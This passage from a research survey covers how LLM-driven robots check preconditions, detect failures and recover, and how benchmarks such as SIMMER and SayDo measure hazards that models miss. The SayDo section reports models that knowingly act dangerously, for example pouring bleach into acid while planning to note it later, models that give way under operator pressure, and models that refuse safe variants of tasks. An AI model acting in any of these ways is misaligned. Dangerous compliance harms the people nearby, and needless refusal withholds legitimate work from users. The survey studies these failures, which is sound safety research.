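DoReMi and Code-as-Monitor generate new conditions for each step. Some conditions should hold during every step, for example that no child is near the open oven. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) include such conditions in a "safety contract", which contains guards, invariants and abort conditions. A guard is a precondition of a particular action, an invariant must hold in every state, and an abort condition describes a danger that must never occur.

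A guard could require an oven to be empty before the robot switches it on. An invariant could require people to stay at least a metre from the open door, and smoke could be an abort condition. The monitor tests guards before the relevant action, invariants after every action, and abort conditions at both points. Any violation stops the robot, and the monitor then refuses all further actions, so the planner can't override the stop. Because the monitor checks invariants only after an action ends, it could fail to notice a child who walked up to the oven during a long movement until that movement finished.

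The conditions come from a hand-written library of hazards based on a safety standard for personal care robots. A language model first checks the command, the room and the system's information about the user for hazards. If it finds one that the library doesn't cover, the system doesn't start until someone adds an entry. This protects against gaps in the library, but not against hazards that the language model misses.

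Most of the published evidence concerns the decision to start a task. On 230 written commands, the system accepted 93% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. It asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o on its own asked on 91% of those, but it also failed to accept nearly half of the safe commands. In a simulated home, the system blocked all 30 hazardous commands, but the test included no safe ones, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. For monitoring during a task, Obi and colleagues report only that the invariants were a useful shield on a real robot. They give no counts of caught violations or false alarms.

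### Judging progress from video

A single image may not show whether a light bulb is tight or a spill has just started. Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's planning model for robots, checks continuous video for success and failure, while its predecessor used snapshots. Hansen and Xu say it can catch failures such as spills, slips and misalignments partway through a step. It can also enforce a condition of its own throughout a task, stopping a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resuming once the area is clear.

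The model was right 57.4% of the time when sorting video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the levels were equally common. The model was much better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. For a robot pouring 50 ml a second, that is an error of about 50 ml, which is tolerable when filling a mug but too large when measuring vanilla essence.

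These figures are for recognising stages and events, so they don't directly measure how often the model catches an unmet precondition.

### Noticing a step that never happened

When someone skips a step, there is no event for a camera to detect. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors can detect skipped steps in a log of household actions. The monitors are intended for a robot helping a person with dementia, so the mistakes in the logs are human ones, such as making instant coffee without stirring it. A program generated 20,000 pairs of logs, each with a correct log and one to be judged. Of the logs to be judged, 12,000 contain errors modelled on clinical studies.

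The monitor receives the name of the task, the objects in the room and the actions so far as text, so it doesn't have to perceive them itself. At each step it estimates the probability that an error has just occurred. Because people do chores in different orders and may still do a missing step later, an omission counts as an error only when the person declares the task finished.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 language model configurations on 60 logs. They scored how well each model's estimates at the final step separated tasks with an omission from the rest. Guessing would score 0.07 and perfect separation would score 1. No language model scored above 0.22, while a smaller model trained on about 17,500 such logs scored 0.46.

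This evidence is weaker than it looks because only about four of the 60 logs had an error that first became detectable at the end. The measure also penalizes a monitor that reports an earlier mistake at the end. OpenAI and Google have since replaced two of the models tested, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, people did much better than the models on errors of all kinds, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.33 for the best language model.

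A simpler program that only tested whether each action's preconditions held raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of the logs with errors. The low rate was by design, since Wang and colleagues kept only mistakes that a person could physically carry out. Stirring is not a precondition of putting down the cup, so a person who skips stirring can still put the cup down.

Another program had the task's goal written in logical form. At the end of the task, it compared that goal with the final state and could confirm omissions without flagging any correct log. During the task, however, it raised false alarms in 62% of the correct logs, because it treated departures from an efficient plan as suspicious and people often work inefficiently. The language models had only the task's name, such as "making toast and coffee", and had to infer what the finished task includes.

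### Hidden conditions, delay and false alarms

All these monitors depend on what the robot can sense. When Zhou and colleagues removed one of their two camera views, average success at shelving a book fell from 65% to 40%, partly because objects hid one another. A second camera wouldn't reveal an oven's temperature or whether there is milk behind a closed fridge door. The robot then has to use another sensor, go and look, ask somebody, or assume that the condition holds. STRIPS treated everything its actions hadn't changed as still true. Looking also has a drawback, since opening a hot oven to check for a frying pan lets the heat out.

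Delay matters most when a failure can't be undone. A glass that slides off a 90 cm counter hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so a robot that checks once a second will usually detect the fall only after the glass has landed. To save the glass, the robot has to monitor an earlier sign, such as how close the glass is to the edge. Slow models make this harder. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can command a robot arm from camera images and adjust to feedback without task-specific training, but cites its delay and cost as reasons to think carefully about where to use such a model in a robot. Code-as-Monitor addresses this by calling the large model once per subgoal and using ordinary code for the fast checks.

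More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose a task has 30 checks and each wrongly reports a problem 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a run with nothing wrong sets off at least one alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{30} \approx 0.45$$

so the monitor would halt about 45% of sound runs. To bring that below 5%, each check could be wrong no more than about once in 600 times.

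An error rate of 2% isn't pessimistic. In the HelpMeOut test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised a false alarm in 30% of the correct logs. With about 20 checks per log, that is a little under 2% per check, again assuming independence. GPT-5.5 raised a false alarm in at least half of the correct logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, and people in 17%.

Most alarms will be false if real problems are uncommon. Suppose 5 runs in 100 go wrong, and the monitor catches nearly all of them but also stops about 43 of the 95 good runs. Only about one stop in ten would be justified, and a household would probably switch the monitor off.

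A robot can reduce false alarms by stopping only after two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm on any one check would fall from 2% to 0.04%, and only about 1% of runs with no real problem would stop. But errors in successive images are rarely independent. If a shadow makes the tray look empty, it will probably still look empty 0.2 seconds later. A second look from another angle helps more but takes longer. Requiring two alarms also means missing more real problems. A check that catches 90% of them would catch 81% if the errors were independent.

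A monitor can have few false alarms simply because it rarely flags anything. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, discuss an older test in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected only 1 of 55 valid plans, but it also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Samani and Atkeson point out that 100 checks would therefore stop seven bad plans and one good one. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad plan would do and what resources the checks require.

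The damage from a false alarm also depends on how the robot responds. Obi and colleagues' monitor makes every halt final, so at the error rates above it would end 45% of sound runs early. DoReMi replans after an alarm. It checks about 150 times in a 30-second task, and if each check had an independent 3% chance of error, only about 1% of runs would finish without a false alarm. Yet with extra training it collected the food in about nine runs out of ten, so either its mistakes were clustered or the robot could usually recover from them by carrying on.

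## What can the robot do after a step has failed?

A monitor can detect that a step has failed, but the robot still has to choose a response. If a one-armed robot can't get a cup into a cupboard, for example, the right response depends on the cause.

| What is wrong | What the robot should do |
| --- | --- |
| The cup caught on the edge of the shelf | Try again, aiming a little higher |
| The door is closed | Insert the missing steps: put the cup down, open the door, pick the cup up |
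| The cupboard is full | Rewrite the rest of the plan, so that the cup goes elsewhere and later steps look for it there |
| The robot has lost track of what it has done | Look round the room and plan the whole task again |
| The door is locked | Ask a person |

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a recovery should change whatever caused the failure, and the robot should stop or ask for help after a limited number of attempts. A little arithmetic shows why the limit can be low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that placing the cup works 80% of the time when the door is open and never when it is closed, and that in 10% of cases the door is closed without the robot having noticed. After $n$ failures, the chance that the door is closed is

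$$P(\text{closed} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^n}$$

This probability is 36% after one failure and 74% after two, so after the second failure the robot should look at the door instead of trying a third time.

When failures are mostly due to chance, stopping early to call for help has little benefit. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compared a robot that kept retrying a task with cubes and one that called for help after two failures in a row. The robot that called for help needed 10.4 seconds of human time per success, and the one that kept retrying needed 2.3, though most of the human time for the robot that called for help went to cubes it had knocked out of reach. An attempt that followed a failure seemed as likely to succeed as any other. The comparison covers only five sessions.

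Starting again wastes finished work. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) found that in 104 failed runs of simulated household chores, the language model carrying out the plan had used 56% of its tokens, the units of text it processes, before the failure. A robot in a real kitchen also can't return the room to its starting state, so it has to make its new plan from the room's current state.

### Telling the model what went wrong

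*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) has a language model choose the missing step. Each of the robot's skills has hand-written preconditions, which the model never sees. If an action fails because a precondition doesn't hold, the program adds an error message to the prompt and asks the model for a corrective action. In one published plan, a character tries to walk to a television while sitting on a couch. The error message is "I am sitting", and the model's correction is to stand up.

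Raman and colleagues varied how much information the message contained. They tested the planner on 100 chores in VirtualHome, each in seven simulated homes, and on six tasks with Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. The share of errors resolved in this table comes from their VirtualHome results, where an error counts as resolved if the plan gets past the failed step before the next error.

| Error message | In the cup example | VirtualHome plans judged correct | Errors resolved | Spot plans judged correct |
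| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, try the next-best action | | 39% | 4% | 13% |
| Failure only | Task failed | 41% | 26% | 18% |
| Action and object | I cannot put cup | 42% | 33% | 20% |
| Cause | The cupboard is closed | 43% | 42% | 32% |
| Cause, with three solved examples | The same | 47% | 64% | 45% |

More detailed error messages clearly helped the model get past errors, but in VirtualHome they improved the quality of the plans much less. Any message raised the share of fully executable plans from 76% to about 98%, and naming the cause added only a point or two to correctness. The effect looks larger on Spot, but those figures come from 12 plans per method, and the raters often disagreed.

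A repair can address an error without completing the task. In one plan for boiling a pot of water, the character switches on the stove and tries to put the pot on it, but gets a precondition error because it doesn't have the pot. The correction is to find the pot, and the plan ends there. Finding the pot is a sensible next step, but the stove is still on with nothing on it, and the character hasn't fetched any water.

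With a different formula for matching the model's words to the available actions, the best version of CAPE had 50% of its plans judged correct both in VirtualHome and on Spot. SayCan scored 29% and 28%. (The paper's abstract gives the gain on Spot as 76.49%, which is the relative increase. The difference is about 22 points.)

SayCan did badly even though Raman and colleagues gave it perfect information about which actions were possible. All its VirtualHome plans could run, but people judged fewer of them correct than plans written with no feedback. Raman and colleagues attribute this to the weakness shown earlier in the sponge example, which is that SayCan relies on the language model's scores to find the step that would make a blocked action possible. The comparison also favored CAPE in one way, because a large part of SayCan's purpose was to estimate whether skills would physically succeed,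 and both planners used skills that were assumed never to fail physically.

### Working out the cause from what the robot saw and heard

CAPE can name a cause only if an engineer has listed the precondition. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, had GPT-4 infer the cause from a record of the failed attempt:

1. A program turns the camera images into a list of relevant objects, their states and their positions relative to one another. It also labels sounds, such as running water.
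2. It keeps the moments when the list changed, a sound began or ended, or the robot finished a subgoal, and describes each in a line of text.
3. GPT-4 reads the description at the end of each subgoal and decides whether the robot achieved it. At the first failure, it reads the earlier descriptions and explains what happened.
4. If every subgoal succeeded but the task failed, GPT-4 compares the plan with the final state and looks for a mistake in the plan.
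5. GPT-4 writes a correction plan from the explanation, the final state and the goal.

In one example, a robot tries to put a pot of water on the stove 44 seconds into the task, but its gripper is empty. The current image can't show why, but the record for second 36 contains the sound of something dropping, so GPT-4 concludes that the robot dropped the pot on the way. In another case, every step worked, but the pot was on the fourth burner and the robot had switched on the second. GPT-4 could find this latent failure because its prompt included a description of the finished task.

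The explanation made the correction plan much more likely to succeed. In 100 simulated failures, plans made with an explanation completed the task about 80% of the time. Plans made without one completed 42% of the tasks in which an action had gone wrong and 56% of those in which the original plan was at fault. When a cup was already in a coffee machine, the planner moved it out of the way first if it had an explanation, but otherwise repeated the original plan.

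An accurate explanation isn't always useful, though. When GPT-4 saw only the end of each subgoal, it explained 77% of the failed actions correctly but repaired 51%. It explained fewer correctly (47%) but repaired more (61%) when it read the whole record at once, without checking subgoals first. An explanation such as "The pot was not in the gripper" can be true but omit where the pot is, so the planner has to guess.

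These repairs used the simulator's records of objects and their states. With real cameras and microphones, GPT-4 correctly explained 11 of 16 failed actions, but only 8 without sound. Liu, Bahety and Song didn't test correction plans on the physical robot. REFLECT works after the attempt has ended and assumes nobody else moves anything in the meantime.

### Changing as little of the plan as possible

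Once the robot has identified the cause of a failure, it can often keep most of its plan. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) combines rules that screen every action with a method for editing only the part of the plan that failed.

The language model first splits the task into two to five subgoals, such as putting the cup away and wiping the counter, and then writes the steps for each. About 250 lines of ordinary code check these steps in order. The code keeps track of where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which things are open and which are switched on. These are the most common rules:

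| Action | What must hold |
| --- | --- |
| Pick up an object | The robot has found something and is holding nothing |
| Place an object | The robot is holding something and has arrived at the right place |
| Put an object in a container | The container is open |
| Open, close or switch something on or off | The robot has found it |

If the plan puts the cup in a closed cupboard, the code blocks that step and returns the reason, and the model revises the subgoal before the robot moves. If a step fails while the robot is working, the repair goes like this:

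1. The program replays the completed actions through the rules to work out the current state.
2. It finds the subgoal that contains the failed step.
3. The model rewrites the remaining steps of that subgoal, using the state, the failed step and the reason for the failure.
4. The rules check the new steps. If they find a violation, the model gets one more try.
5. The program adds the later subgoals back unchanged.

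A repair therefore takes one or two calls to the model. In tests with one deliberate failure per task, SAGE needed an average of 1.18 calls. Three methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan needed 2.87 to 3.71, so SAGE used 32% to 41% as many. On longer tasks, this percentage was slightly smaller.

All the methods recovered every time, so SAGE evidently lost no reliability in this test. But the test can't show which method is most reliable when failures are harder or come in groups. The saving applies only to repairs. Over a whole task, SAGE used about seven times as many tokens as a planner that writes its plan all at once.

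Running the rules themselves takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan. Across 38 tasks and four language models, they blocked 206 actions that would have violated a precondition. Adding them to a planner with no checks of its own raised the share of steps accepted by the simulator by about 11 percentage points. The gains for the other three planners were small enough to be chance, although the abstract reports a gain for every planner. In a separate test in VirtualHome, the rules increased the number of executable plans for small models and slightly reduced it for a larger one, and the plans reached their goals no more often.

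A weakness of the repair method is that it calculates the current state from the robot's own past actions instead of observing it. If the robot opened the cupboard and somebody then closed it, the calculated state would still show it as open, and the rules would accept a new plan that puts the cup straight in. The published rule for opening things also doesn't require a free hand, so a one-armed robot could be given a plan to open the door while holding the cup.

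Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIV*, use camera images and robot feedback for the current state. Their program works out which conditions the repair must restore, and a planner then looks for steps that restore them. The program starts from the goal $g$ and goes backwards through the unfinished actions that it wants to keep. For each action $a$, it removes the conditions that $a$ will bring about and adds the ones that $a$ needs:

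$$g \leftarrow \big(g \setminus \mathrm{add}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a)$$

If the goal is a cup in the cupboard and the only action left is placing it there, the calculation removes "cup in cupboard" and adds "cup in hand" and "cupboard open". When the robot is holding the cup but the cupboard is closed, a planner with the rule that opening a door takes a free hand will find three steps: put the cup down, open the cupboard, pick the cup up. The program then checks the repair together with the rest of the plan, while SAGE's repair checks only the new steps.

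In 100 simulated runs with disturbances, LOGIV completed 60% of the tasks and repeated an average of 0.2 finished actions whose results were still good. When Lu and colleagues had it replan everything that was left, it completed 54% and repeated an average of 1.6 such actions. The difference in success could be chance, but the extra repetition is to be expected. On physical robots, adding LOGIV raised successes from 12 to 17 out of 30.

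### Rewriting the controller during the task

A robot can have the right plan but carry it out wrongly, for example by repeatedly closing its gripper a centimetre too high to grasp a cup. To address such errors, *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5.5 rewrite the short program that moves a simulated arm. After the program has run for 50 time steps, GPT-5.5 uses two camera views, the arm's position and the previous code to write a new version. It does this about ten times per task.

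With rewriting, the arm completed 20 of 57 tasks (35.1%), compared with 2 (3.5%) when GPT-5.5 wrote the program once at the start. The confidence intervals, recalculated from the percentages and group sizes, overlap in two of the three groups of tasks, although Naouali and colleagues report no overlap in any group. The overall difference is still too large to be luck.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from repair. The published prompt instructs the model to write code for only the next phase of the task. If the version that wrote its program once used the same prompt, as the description of the comparison suggests, it had little chance of finishing a task with several phases even when nothing went wrong. The logs give a more direct measure of repair. The gripper missed at least once in 55 of 75 attempts to pick up and place an object. In 15 of those 55 (27%), the arm later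 lifted the object, typically three rewrites after the miss.

The rewriting is also slow. The median time for each new program was 18.8 seconds, or about three minutes over a whole task. The simulator supplied the positions of the objects.

Newer models recover more often. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra on 12 sets of manipulation tasks, in which it controlled robots directly by giving numerical targets for each movement. The model recovered from 39% of its failed actions within ten further actions and from 58% by the end of the attempt. Half of its successful attempts included a failure that it corrected. It was still less likely to complete a task when actions failed, completing 75% of tasks with no failed actions and 40% of those with one or two.

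### Failures that no plan can repair

In most of these experiments, a failed step does little harm. When a robot in a simulated home tries to put a cup in a closed cupboard, it gets an error message and the cup is undamaged. A physical robot may break a glass against the door before detecting that it is closed, and its repair plan then has to start with sweeping up the pieces.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) models five kinds of outcome that a robot can't reverse: an object that falls out of reach, a burnt-out motor, an object dropped where neither of two arms can get it, spilled grains, and steps done in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before filling it. The last kind is common in kitchens. A robot can't undo cracking an egg into the wrong bowl or burning a pan of onions, but it can throw the food away and start again if there are more ingredients.

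For such steps, the robot has to check the preconditions before it acts, and *Physical AI* recommends settling any doubt while a correction is still possible. *HarnessPAI* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) goes further because physical actions are hard to reverse. Its system fixes the program, including the checks, before a run and revises it only between runs, the opposite of what VLCP does. This suits a chore the robot repeats every day, but leaves the robot less free to deal with a new problem, such as a cupboard that is locked for the first time.

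The order of the steps can also help. If the oven is broken, a robot that preheats it before cracking the eggs will find out while the eggs are still whole.

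## Which omissions pass every check?

The repairs described so far all start with a sign of trouble, such as an error message, a missed grasp or the sound of a pot hitting the floor. Some omissions produce no such sign. A robot can slice raw chicken on a cutting board, cook the chicken, then slice lettuce on the same board without washing it and serve a salad. The salad may make somebody ill, but every action succeeded, so the robot has no reason to replan.

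*SIMMER*, the kitchen test on which LLM+P produced no plans, is designed mainly to count latent failures like this one. It counts them separately from immediate failures, in which an unmet precondition blocks an action, as when a robot tries to chop lettuce that is still in the fridge.

### A simulated kitchen with germs

The researchers collected cooking instructions from wikiHow and Instructables, another how-to site, and chose 100 dishes, from custard yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes. A dish takes about 27 actions on average. GPT-5.4 extracted the actions and objects from the instructions and drafted most of their definitions, and people corrected its work. The finished kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, defined much as they would be in STRIPS.

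The program that runs the plans does more than a STRIPS planner would. It goes through a plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and updating the state of the kitchen. It also records hidden changes: raw meat contaminates any surface it touches, and that surface contaminates the next food. After the last action, the program inspects the final state for problems that blocked nothing along the way. The salad goes like this:

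| Action | Preconditions | What the program records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slice the raw chicken | Met | The board is contaminated |
| Cook the chicken | Met | The chicken is safe to eat |
| Slice the lettuce on the same board | Met | The lettuce is contaminated |
| Serve the salad | Met | Final inspection: contaminated food served |

Some latent failures are reversible. A cook who forgets to salt the soup can add salt later. *SIMMER* classes the contaminated lettuce as irreversible because no later action can rescue the salad. (Cooking the lettuce would kill the bacteria, and the program accepts contaminated food that the robot then cooks, but the result wouldn't be a salad.)

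### What six models left out

Six language models each wrote a complete plan, without feedback, for each of 100 dishes, so the figures in this table are both counts and percentages. The last column, calculated from the other columns, shows how many plans break no listed precondition but still have a latent failure.

| Model | No failure | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | Latent failure only |
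| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 | 1 |

A program that checked only preconditions would have passed 81 of the 600 plans, but 38 of those 81 (47%) had a latent failure.

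The immediate failures are less informative about unstated preconditions than they look, because the prompt listed every action's preconditions and the rule that the robot can hold only one object at a time. Most of these failures broke the robot's physical limits, for example by having it grab an egg while already holding a bowl. *SIMMER* attributes them to models' lack of a physical understanding of actions, but the models only had to follow written rules, and they lost track of them over a long plan. The one-object rule is also stricter than most kitchens require, since a person or a two-armed robot can hold a bowl in one hand and an egg in the other.

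The latent failures are better evidence of missing common sense, because this prompt didn't mention hygiene or switching anything off. Two people sorted these failures by cause into three groups, with substantial agreement.

The most common cause was losing track of how contamination spreads. In one of GPT-5.4's plans, the robot picks up raw bacon at step 14, then handles bread at step 46 and parmesan at step 53 without washing its hands. The second cause was ignoring requirements that recipes don't state, such as washing an ingredient first. The third was neglecting what should be done after reaching the goal. The planners left the fridge open in the beer task, and the bacon plan ends with the stove still on.

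Recipes would have given the models little information about hygiene. *Content Analysis of Food Safety Information in Apple-Drying Recipes* found handwashing instructions in only three blogs and two guides from agricultural extension services, and in none of the videos or cookbooks it examined.

### Washing the eggs

Some of these latent failures may be mistakes in the benchmark. The eggs in the simulated kitchen start out dirty, and the final inspection counts unwashed food as a failure. *SIMMER* justifies this by saying that food safety norms require cooks to wash dirty eggshells before cracking them.

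The US Department of Agriculture, however, tells consumers not to wash eggs, because pores in the shell can draw in the water and any bacteria with it. American processors have usually washed the eggs already. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Advice on safe storage, handling and use of eggs for catering* tells caterers not to use dirty eggs at all. A model could therefore lose marks for following official advice. The published results don't show how many latent failures came from eggs, which are common in recipes.

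The other hygiene rules are sounder. USDA's *Washing Food* recommends washing hands after touching raw meat, cleaning cutting boards, and rinsing fruit and vegetables before preparing them.

The benchmark probably also misses some latent failures. In the published outline of the program, the final inspection checks for contaminated food, uncooked food, unwashed food and appliances left on. These checks wouldn't catch biscuits baked on an ungreased tray or a cake made without baking powder, even though the cake is one of the paper's own examples of a latent failure. The builders had to list the ways a dish can go wrong, so they faced McCarthy's problem too. The true rate of latent failures could be higher or lower than the 29–56% in the table.

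### Feedback removes only the errors it reports

One way to improve a plan is to let the model see the result of each action before it chooses the next. ReAct, a widely used method of this kind, has a language model alternate between reasoning and acting. The researchers tried it with GPT-5.4, along with Inner Monologue and several methods that give no feedback. With ReAct and Inner Monologue, the program reported the state of the kitchen to the model after each action.

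| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans with no failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| ProgPrompt | 2.64 | 1.83 | 19% |
| Inner Monologue, with feedback | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct, with feedback | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Examples of latent failures in the prompt | 1.06 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Plan, then revise with a checklist | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
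| Predict the consequences of each action | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

ReAct nearly eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, and fewer plans were free of error. Ninety of the 100 ReAct plans had some failure, and there were only six immediate failures in total, so at least 84 plans must have had a latent one. Without feedback, the number was 56.

Feedback didn't reduce latent failures because it doesn't flag them. If the robot slices lettuce on a contaminated board, the feedback is that the slicing worked. Latent failures in fact became more common, which *SIMMER* attributes to the model adding actions to get past errors, since each extra action is another chance to create a hazard. For example, a robot holding raw bacon tries to pick up a plate and gets an error because its hand is full, so it puts the bacon on the counter, which fixes the error but contaminates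 the counter.

The explanation is plausible, but the published totals don't show how much of the increase it accounts for. A model that chooses one action at a time may also take less account of how the plan should end, and so leave the stove on. Counting the extra actions and sorting ReAct's latent failures by cause would help separate these explanations.

For the monitors described earlier, the result means that better detection of unmet preconditions won't necessarily produce safer food.

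### Asking about consequences

The most successful method in the table, called counterfactual foresight simulation, gives the model no feedback. Before each action, the prompt has the model work out what the robot is holding, where everything is and which appliances are on. The model then checks the action's preconditions, predicts its effects and looks for hazards, and revises the action if it finds a problem. The model must also consider whether everything will be in a safe state at the end.

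With this prompt, GPT-5.4 corrected the bacon plan mostly by reordering its steps. The robot handled the bread and parmesan first, picked up the bacon at step 27 and switched off the stove before serving. Across all 100 dishes, the share of plans with no failure rose from 13% to 54%, and the method cost about a twenty-fifth as much as ReAct.

The researchers tested the two main parts of the prompt separately.

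| Prompt asks about | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| State of the robot and kitchen | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Keeping track of the state cut immediate failures by 61% but had no effect on latent ones. This makes sense for contamination, because a model can track where the cutting board is without recording what was on it earlier. It is more surprising for appliances, because the state questions include which appliances are on, yet answering them evidently didn't lead the model to turn more of them off.

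The hazard questions halved latent failures, partly by naming hazards such as touching ready-to-eat food without washing hands, using the same board for raw protein and vegetables, and serving uncooked eggs. The final inspection checks for the results of these same mistakes. The improvement therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can often act on a hazard when a person has listed it. It is much weaker evidence that the model could identify hazards on its own, and a prompt written for kitchens might do little for a robot cleaning a bathroom.

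The researchers also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from low for the ordinary plans to high for the new prompt, and they turned on extra reasoning for Claude Opus 4.6. These two models improved most, to 54 and 52 plans without failures. Among the four models whose settings stayed the same, DeepSeek went from 1 to 26 and Gemini from 17 to 24, while Llama and Qwen didn't improve. The prompt clearly helps some models by itself, but part of GPT-5.4's gain may come from the extra reasoning.

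The list of hazards probably mattered more for latent failures than the reasoning or the step-by-step prediction did. When GPT-5.4 revised finished plans using a checklist that covered food safety and appliances, apparently at the low setting, 14 had a latent failure, compared with 17 with step-by-step prediction. The prediction method's big advantage was in preventing immediate failures.

(The size of the improvement is a little uncertain. The main results imply that the prediction prompt prevented 0.77 latent failures per plan, whereas a significance test in the appendix gives 0.58, with no explanation for the difference.)

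People also benefit from a reminder. *Food Safety in Home Kitchens*, a review of research on home cooking, describes an experiment in which two groups made chicken salad from the same recipe. One group's copy included a message about keeping raw meat juices away from other ingredients and utensils. That group's salads contained significantly fewer bacteria, and the estimated risk of illness was a quarter of the other group's. In another study in the review, people making chicken salad took only 57% of the important hygiene measures. These results suggest that many home cooks would also fail *SIMMER*'s final inspection, though it has no human score for comparison.

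### Naming a hazard and going ahead

The models in *SIMMER* may have left out a step because they failed to identify the hazard, or because they identified it but failed to act on it. Other tests separate these two failures. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) scores models separately on answering questions about household hazards and on dealing with hazards while doing a chore. *IS-Bench* (2025) focuses on hazards that can arise from the robot's own actions, and found that models completed fewer than 40% of tasks safely.

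*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured how models' behaviour changes when they control a robot. It used newer models than *SIMMER*, whose experiments took place in March 2026. In each of its eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a kitchen, something in the scene makes an ordinary request dangerous. In one, a person asks the robot to light a candle that sits a few centimetres below a cotton curtain. In another, the robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is in a child's toy box.

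Each scene violates what this report calls a commonsense precondition. A candle needs clear space above it before anyone lights it, but nothing physically stops the robot from lighting it under a curtain. Unlike the kitchen plans, these tasks can't be fixed by adding a step. In the hazardous version of each task, the only safe response is to decline and tell a person.

Alt presented each task in six settings. At one extreme, the model read a description and answered a question about what an imagined robot should do. At the other, it controlled a simulated robot arm, choosing one skill at a time from camera images. If the model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without giving any more information about the hazard. Each model did each task ten times in each setting.

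Models chose the dangerous action in 14% of the chat runs and 47% of the simulator runs. These are averages across models that differed sharply. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, while closed-weight developers keep them private.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous action in chat | Dangerous action with simulated arm | Harmless tasks unfinished with simulated arm |
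| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 2% | 80% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 12% | 80% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 42% | 90% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 25% | 23% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 4% | 0% | 25% |

The rate rose by 65 percentage points for the three open-weight models combined and fell by 1 point for the three closed-weight models. The uncertainty range for the closed-weight models runs from a 13-point fall to an 8-point rise. Controlling a robot therefore doesn't always make a model less safe. Alt suggests that the developers of the closed-weight models may have covered actions more thoroughly in their safety training, but the experiment can't test that.

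Across all six settings, models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe runs. Many of those runs were single answers about what a robot should do. The figure was 55% for runs in which the model chose actions one at a time, which are more relevant to a working robot. In one such run, DeepSeek recognised that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour anyway and "mention in the final report" what would happen.

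In another 32% of the unsafe step-by-step runs, the model's visible output didn't mention the hazard. Some models show little of their reasoning, so this doesn't prove that they missed it. Others may not have seen the hazard. DeepSeek never lit the candle in its ten step-by-step runs with a written sensor log, which gave the curtain's height as 7 cm above the candle. It lit the candle in all ten simulator runs, where it had to judge the distance from camera images. In one of those runs, its reasoning before lighting the candle identified the lighter and the candle but not the curtain.

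The knife is a better example of a model failing to act on a condition it has learned, because recognising that a knife is going into a toy box takes no fine judgement. Models put the knife there in 4 of 240 single answers but 69 of 120 step-by-step runs.

Pressure from the operator accounts for 41% of the unsafe runs, and for most of Claude Fable 5.2's. In 220 step-by-step runs, Claude took the dangerous action twice on the original request and 54 times after the operator pressed it. Models that gave way usually did so after the first reassurance, such as being told that the fridge was fine for a bottle that held a *Salmonella* culture. The two GPT models never gave way. Pressure matters less for the original problem of unstated conditions, since a robot that objects to a request has already noticed what the instruction left out.

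These results come from one simulated arm and eleven scenes, each built around one serious hazard. A 27-action plan contains many small chances to forget something, and none is as obvious as a knife among toys, so the results don't show that the newer closed-weight models would write safer recipes. All six models also ran at a low reasoning setting.

The safest models declined or stopped to ask more often than necessary. When Alt changed the scenes to allow a safe way to do the task, such as by adding a clear strip of worktop for the knife, the GPT models still declined or asked in 84% of the step-by-step runs. Some of the harmless tasks in the table went unfinished because a movement failed in the simulator, and others because the model stopped to ask whether it could empty a harmless liquid into the sink.

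## Do robots trained end to end still need the steps spelled out?

The models in those kitchen tests chose actions by name, so a person or a program could read each plan and look for a missing step. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead produces the robot's movements itself, without being given a list of actions and their preconditions.

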